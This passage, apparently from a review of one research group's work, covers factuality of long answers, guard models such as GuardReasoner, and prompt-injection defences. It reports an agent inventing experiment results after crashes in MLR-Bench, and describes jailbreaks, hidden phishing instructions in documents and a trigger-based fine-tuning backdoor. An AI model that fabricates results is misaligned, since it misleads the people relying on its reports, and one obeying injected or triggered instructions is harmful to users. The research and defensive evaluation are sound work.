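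The FActScore gains probably overstate the improvement, and the SAFE gain of about 8 points is a better guide. When three people checked 786 statements from biographies for a separate study by the group, FActScore matched their majority verdict only 70% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE. FActScore's main weakness is rejecting true statements that are missing from the one Wikipedia page it uses. Facts from DBpedia are likely to appear on that page, so adding them can make an answer easier to verify without making it more accurate.

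Sui and colleagues then damaged the graph by swapping the labels on edges, replacing labels with similar but wrong ones, attaching edges to the wrong nodes, or deleting edges. Once about half the edges were damaged, answers based on separate facts or chains became worse than those from step-by-step reasoning without a graph. Answers based on connected subgraphs held up better, perhaps because the intact facts around a bad one give the model some context.

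The researchers argue that real knowledge graphs are unlikely to be half wrong. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but the test damaged edges throughout the graph. Someone who wanted to mislead the model about one person could change only the few facts about that person, which would barely raise the overall error rate.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

The study that compared the fact-checkers also tested whether longer answers are less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. They checked each statement against Wikipedia and, if it failed, against Google results. This two-stage check agreed with the human majority 89% of the time.

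The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. If the number of statements grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains almost nine times as many false statements as a 100-word one. For 140 other topics, such as viruses, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which is that early mistakes cause later ones. The researchers put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence of a biography and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. Errors tended to occur next to each other, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared beyond the next statement.

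The length of the preceding text, another possible explanation, had little effect on the model's accuracy. The researchers asked for a 200-word section on each person's career after an early-life section of varying length. When the early-life section grew from 100 words to about 400, the accuracy of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the text between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points for every pair of topics. This is indirect support, because the researchers couldn't see which facts the model knew. They also tested only one model. If the explanation is right, retrieval should help most with long answers on narrow subjects, but they left testing that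 for future work.

### When text and pictures disagree

For models that describe images, the picture is the outside evidence. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) uses CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to guide the describing model as it writes.

*Words or Vision* (2025) tested models on images paired with text that was correct, wrong or irrelevant. When the text contradicted the image, most models favoured the text, and open models did so more than proprietary ones. Qwen2-VL-7B favoured the text more often when the text was wrong (29%) than when it was correct (13%). Claude Sonnet was the hardest to mislead. A search that returns a wrong caption could therefore make a model's answer worse, even when the image shows the right answer.

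### MLR-Bench: invented experiments

AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools, can also make up the results of their own work. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. It covers four stages: proposing an idea, writing a plan, running experiments and writing the paper. Two language models grade the work, and ten experienced human reviewers graded some of the papers as a check.

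Six models produced ideas and plans for all 201 tasks, and both graders gave most of these high marks. The experiments were much worse. Chen and colleagues gave 10 tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 8 of them it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. The abstract's 80% figure comes from these 10 tasks, which were hand-picked. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The agent also dates from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

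The logs show that when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when instructed not to fabricate results. One human reviewer grew suspicious because random guessing, which should score about 0.5, had scored 0.65.

The grades are less reliable than the counts of fabricated results. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between how much the models disagreed with humans and how much humans disagreed with each other, but the two model graders often disagreed with each other. When the group's own agent wrote complete papers using o4-mini, Gemini gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 and Claude gave them 5.7. The two graders also disagreed about whether this agent was better than a competing one, AI Scientist V2.

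Retrieval doesn't solve this problem, because the result of a new experiment isn't in any database until someone runs it. The agent already had the error message in its own log and needed to report that the experiment had failed. Retrieval could help with false references, but the group's agent already used a search model to find related papers, and five of its 10 papers still cited work that doesn't exist.

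Checking the agent's work is more promising. The model graders, which could read the code and logs, caught more fabricated results than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers.

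## How well do the group's defences against misuse work?

The group's main defence is GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it labels a request or reply as harmful. It had the highest average score in the group's own tests in 2025, but later experiments suggest that the reasoning adds little accuracy on standard benchmarks. The group also developed a defence against instructions hidden in the text a model reads. In tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from as much as 86% to under 3%, but the attackers were assumed not to know about the defence.

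Jailbreaks can get around a chat model's safety training. In FlipAttack, a 2025 ICML conference paper, Yue Liu and others in the group showed that disguised requests often got past the chat models and guard models of the time.

A guard model adds a second check that can stop a harmful request before the chat model answers it, or a harmful reply before the user sees it. It can fail by missing harmful content or by blocking harmless content, and the F1 score reflects both errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a guard model flags 90 requests, of which 80 are harmful. It misses 20 harmful requests and blocks 10 harmless ones. Its precision is 89%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 score is 84, which is about GuardReasoner's average.

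### GuardReasoner: reasoning before the verdict

Most earlier guard models gave only a label. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one to reason in steps before answering three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the chat model refused it, and whether the reply is harmful.

The training examples came from four labelled public datasets. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each request with its reply and correct labels, and told it to write the reasoning that leads to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples averaging 3.6 reasoning steps. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce both the reasoning and the labels.

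The next stage concentrated on hard cases. The fine-tuned model judged each training example several times, and the researchers kept the examples that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. To make these cases more varied, they added ones found by three more models, each trained on a different part of the data. For each case, they took one right output and one wrong output and trained the model to prefer the right one, using this loss:

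loss = −α log σ(A − B)

A measures how much more likely the right output has become since the start of this stage, and B measures the same for the wrong output. The function σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, A and B are both 0, so the loss is 0.69α. The loss falls as the right output becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

The weight α is larger for harder cases. It equals 1 plus an adjustment between −0.2 and 0.2 that depends on the number of wrong attempts minus the number of right ones. If the model makes four attempts at each case and the adjustment is linear, a case gets a weight of 1.2 for three wrong attempts, 1.0 for two and 0.8 for one.

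Liu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks: six for requests, five for replies and two for refusals. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Requests | Replies | Refusals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 | 81.75 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.66 | 77.04 | 90.13 | 79.94 |
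| GPT-4o with reasoning | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 | 78.62 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

The 8B GuardReasoner model beats GPT-4o with reasoning by 5.47 points in the paper's table, although the abstract gives 5.74 and the abstract of a workshop version gives 5.65. It beats WildGuard, the best earlier guard model, by only about 2 points.

The lead of almost 21 points over LLaMA Guard 3 is partly due to refusal detection. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a different group, says that LLaMA Guard 3 doesn't support this task. On the other two tasks, the lead is about 14 points. The comparison with general chat models is also uneven, because GPT-4o declined to process 37% of the test items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 46%. The researchers counted these cases as verdicts of "harmful" or "refused".

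An outside test supports the main result. *REALGUARD* reports a mean F1 of 83.95 for GuardReasoner 8B, almost the same as the original figure. But it also reports scores between 82.8 and 84.5 for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard, which don't write out any reasoning. The Qwen3Guard scores depend on how the testers converted the models' labels into "harmful" and "harmless".

Reasoning also makes GuardReasoner slower. The 8B model writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a version trained only on labels. In the original tests, this raised the average time per query from 14 to 36 milliseconds on one graphics processor. With only eight queries processed at a time, *REALGUARD* measured 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner 8B and 64 for Qwen3Guard 8B.

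### The relabelled benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also report a much higher mean F1, 90.98 for the 8B model, after correcting labels in the benchmarks. They asked three annotators to relabel cases where the model disagreed with the original label, and showed them the model's verdict and explanation.

Some of the original labels are probably wrong, and an explanation can help an annotator see why. But the annotators reviewed only the model's apparent errors. Wrong labels that matched the model's output went uncorrected, so the review was much more likely to raise the score than to lower it. The explanations may also have persuaded annotators to accept the model's output in borderline cases.

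On harmful requests, two other models gained less from the new labels, which supports this concern. GuardReasoner 8B's score rose by 8.8 points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o with reasoning and 0.9 for LLaMA Guard 3. A fairer check would have annotators label a random sample without seeing any model's classification. Until someone does that, 84.09 is the better estimate.

### Does the reasoning cause the improvement?

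Researchers can test whether reasoning helps by training the same model on the same examples with and without it. Liu and colleagues did this for GuardReasoner. Na (2026) repeated the comparison on GuardReasoner's training data in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, made a similar comparison with other data in *Safety Through Reasoning*, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write the explanations. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

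| Comparison | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1B model | 81.01 | 74.71 |
| Liu and colleagues, 8B model | 83.34 | 67.48 |
| Na, 1B model | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, 8B model, standard tests | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, 8B model, custom policies | 87.8 | 84.5 |

The gains in the first two rows are probably large because the label-only models are weak. The 8B label-only model surprisingly scored lower than the 1B one, though both had the same training data. It also scored 11 points lower than an 8B model trained on the labels of just one of the four datasets, mainly because its refusal score was 57 rather than 88. Compared with that better label-only model, the gain from reasoning is 4.5 points instead of 15.9. A smaller problem is that the 1B model's three task scores average 72.28, not the 74.71 that the paper lists.

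Na's 1B label-only model scored 81.42, almost 7 points more than Liu and colleagues got with the same base model and nearly the same examples. Adding reasoning made no measurable difference. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds, and the scores varied by no more than about 0.4 points.

This comparison used a training method that needs less computation, adjusting a small set of added weights in one pass through the data. GuardReasoner's training adjusted all the weights in three passes and then added the stage on hard cases. But even the fully trained, published GuardReasoner 1B scored only 82.05 in Na's tests, at most 0.6 points above the label-only model. In the original paper, the stage on hard cases added between 0.7 and 1 point, so most of GuardReasoner's reported improvement depends on the comparison with a model trained on labels alone.

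A possible explanation is that the model decides on its verdict before it writes the reasoning. Na generated the reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict differed from the original in only 5% of cases. This shows that the wording of the reasoning rarely affects the verdict, but it doesn't show what the model would have decided without reasoning. Na also estimated the model's verdict from its internal state while it wrote the reasoning. The estimated confidence that the content was harmful averaged about 0.67 both early on and just before the verdict, though it could have changed in individual cases without changing the average.

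GuardReasoner's training data may encourage this. GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote the explanations, so a model trained on them learns to justify a label more than to work one out.

### False alarms

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. Na therefore set each guard model to flag 1% of harmless content and measured how much harmful content it caught. GuardReasoner caught 10%, while LeanGuard, Na's own label-only classifier with 395 million parameters, caught 45%.

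Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At this setting, both models would block about 99 harmless requests, but GuardReasoner would catch 10 of the harmful ones and LeanGuard 45. Na attributes the gap to GuardReasoner's confidence scores, which are nearly always close to 0 or 1. This makes it hard to raise the threshold without losing many correct detections. The group found similar overconfidence in chatbots.

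LeanGuard's mean F1 was 82.90, slightly above GuardReasoner 1B's, with about a hundredth of the computation. The comparison shows that a small classifier can be enough for the standard benchmarks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard also has a different, newer base model.

### New policies and explanations

The best evidence that reasoning helps guard models comes from tests on rules that were not in their training data. A bank might forbid its chatbot to give financial advice, for example, while a game company might allow slurs that a general guard model would block. Sreedhar and colleagues gave each guard model a written policy of this kind and found that reasoning raised average F1 by 3.3 points, compared with 0.9 points on standard tests.

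Nearly all of this gain came from CoSA, one of the two custom-policy benchmarks, where the score rose from 81.8 to 88.2. On the other, DynaGuard, it rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. CoSA's policies more often contradict the rules the model learned in training, so reasoning plausibly helps more there. CoSA scores are also noisier, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between repeated runs of a reasoning model.

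Short reasoning gave part of the benefit of full reasoning. A model that wrote only one sentence of reasoning scored 84.1 on standard tests, the same as the full-reasoning model, and 85.4 on custom policies. It took 35% longer than a model that gave only a label, while the full-reasoning model took 171% longer.

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that could work with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, it scored 84.7 on standard tests, 1.5 points above the model trained only on labels. Reasoning in the training data may help even when the model doesn't reason before answering. Na's comparison did not test this. On custom policies, turning reasoning on raised its score from 85.5 to 86.8. A company could leave reasoning off for routine checks and turn it on when its policy changes.

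Written reasoning can also help a person review a decision, even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. However, a convincing explanation may not be the real reason for the decision. Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether people agreed with the model after reading its explanation, a measure they call a "crude proxy" for how well it explains itself.

Producing explanations only on request may take less computation. *REALGUARD* starts from GuardReasoner's trained models but replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps that produce no text. A separate model writes an explanation when someone asks for one. The 8B version had a mean F1 of 84.91 and took 57 milliseconds per decision, about a fourteenth of GuardReasoner's time in the same test. The explanation model learned from shortened versions of GuardReasoner's training explanations, so its output could also differ from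 the real reason for a decision.

### Pictures and reasoning traces

*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to images. Its training set has about 123,000 examples of text, images and combinations of the two, with 631,000 reasoning steps. After fine-tuning, the model undergoes reinforcement learning on its own new attempts instead of a fixed set of right and wrong outputs. A 2026 successor extends the series to video and audio, but Hooi is not a listed author.

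Chat models that reason before answering create another problem for guard models. A 2025 survey led by Cheng Wang, listed on Hooi's ACL Anthology page, classifies the risks, attacks and defences specific to these models. One risk is that a model's reasoning contains harmful details even when its final answer is harmless. Many services show this reasoning to users.

In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces, and all six did worse on the traces. For text from the chatbot Grok 3, WildGuard's F1 score fell from 67 on answers to 53 on reasoning, and LLaMA Guard 4's fell from 45 to 29. GuardReasoner was not one of the six, but it was trained on requests and replies rather than long reasoning traces, so it may have the same weakness.

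### Prompt injection

Guard models screen for harmful content, but an instruction can cause harm without looking dangerous. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them by mistake. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a phishing site. This is an indirect attack, because the user is the victim. In a direct attack, the user tries to make an application do something its developer didn't intend.

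Yulin Chen led the group's main papers on this problem. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to detect and remove hidden instructions in documents before the chat model reads them. They built two test sets of 900 questions, each with a document and a hidden instruction that promotes a phishing link, an advertisement or propaganda.

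General chat models and existing detectors often failed to recognize the altered documents. Detectors that the researchers trained on sets of about 19,000 documents did much better. They rarely flagged clean documents similar to their training data, but they raised more false alarms on documents from other sources. That could be a serious problem for a web search tool, which handles pages of every kind.

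The researchers then compared two ways to remove the hidden instruction. One splits the document into sentences and deletes every sentence the detector flags. The other trains a model to copy out the hidden instruction, then deletes the matching text. The first method worked better overall, but the second worked better when the instruction was at the end of the document, where attacks are most effective. Both methods left some hidden instructions in place.

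The other defence lets the chat model read the hidden instruction but filters what it writes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, noticed that a model sometimes mentions which instruction it is following, even when the instruction comes from an attacker. Their method has three steps:

1. A program puts the user's instruction on line 1, splits the document into numbered lines below it, and sends everything to the model.
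2. The model states the line number of each instruction it follows before giving its answer to that instruction.
3. The program keeps the answer to line 1 and deletes the rest.

If a web page has a hidden instruction on line 7, the model may follow it, but the user never sees the result. The researchers tested the method on 208 examples of direct attacks. The table shows how often an attack combining several techniques succeeded.

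| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Reminder of the original instruction | 39.9% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning (StruQ) | 2.4% | 30.3% | 13.5% |
| Citing the instruction | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

With the new defence, none of the five types of attack succeeded on more than 2.9% of examples (6 of 208) for any of these three models. The defence needs no training, so developers can use it with commercial models whose weights they can't change. But it depends on the model following the required format. Some models didn't do this reliably, which made their ordinary answers worse, so the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt.

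The main weakness of the evaluation is that, for attacks written as ordinary text, Chen and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use. They call attacks designed around a particular defence "highly impractical". FRAUDAR's resistance to disguise, by contrast, held even against an opponent who knew the method. Attackers can often guess a company's defences or learn them by trial and error, even if the company keeps them secret. An attacker who knew about the line numbers could try to make the model cite line 1 for the wrong answer. If the model did so, the filter would keep that answer.

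The group's own attacks show why defences that stop most older attacks may not stop newer ones. According to the abstracts on Hooi's ACL Anthology page, TopicAttack, which Chen also led in 2025, succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, even against various defences. In another of Chen's 2025 papers, attackers who can tamper with a model's fine-tuning data train it to obey any instruction that appears with a secret trigger. This defeated the existing defences, including fine-tuning a model to prioritise the user's instructions.
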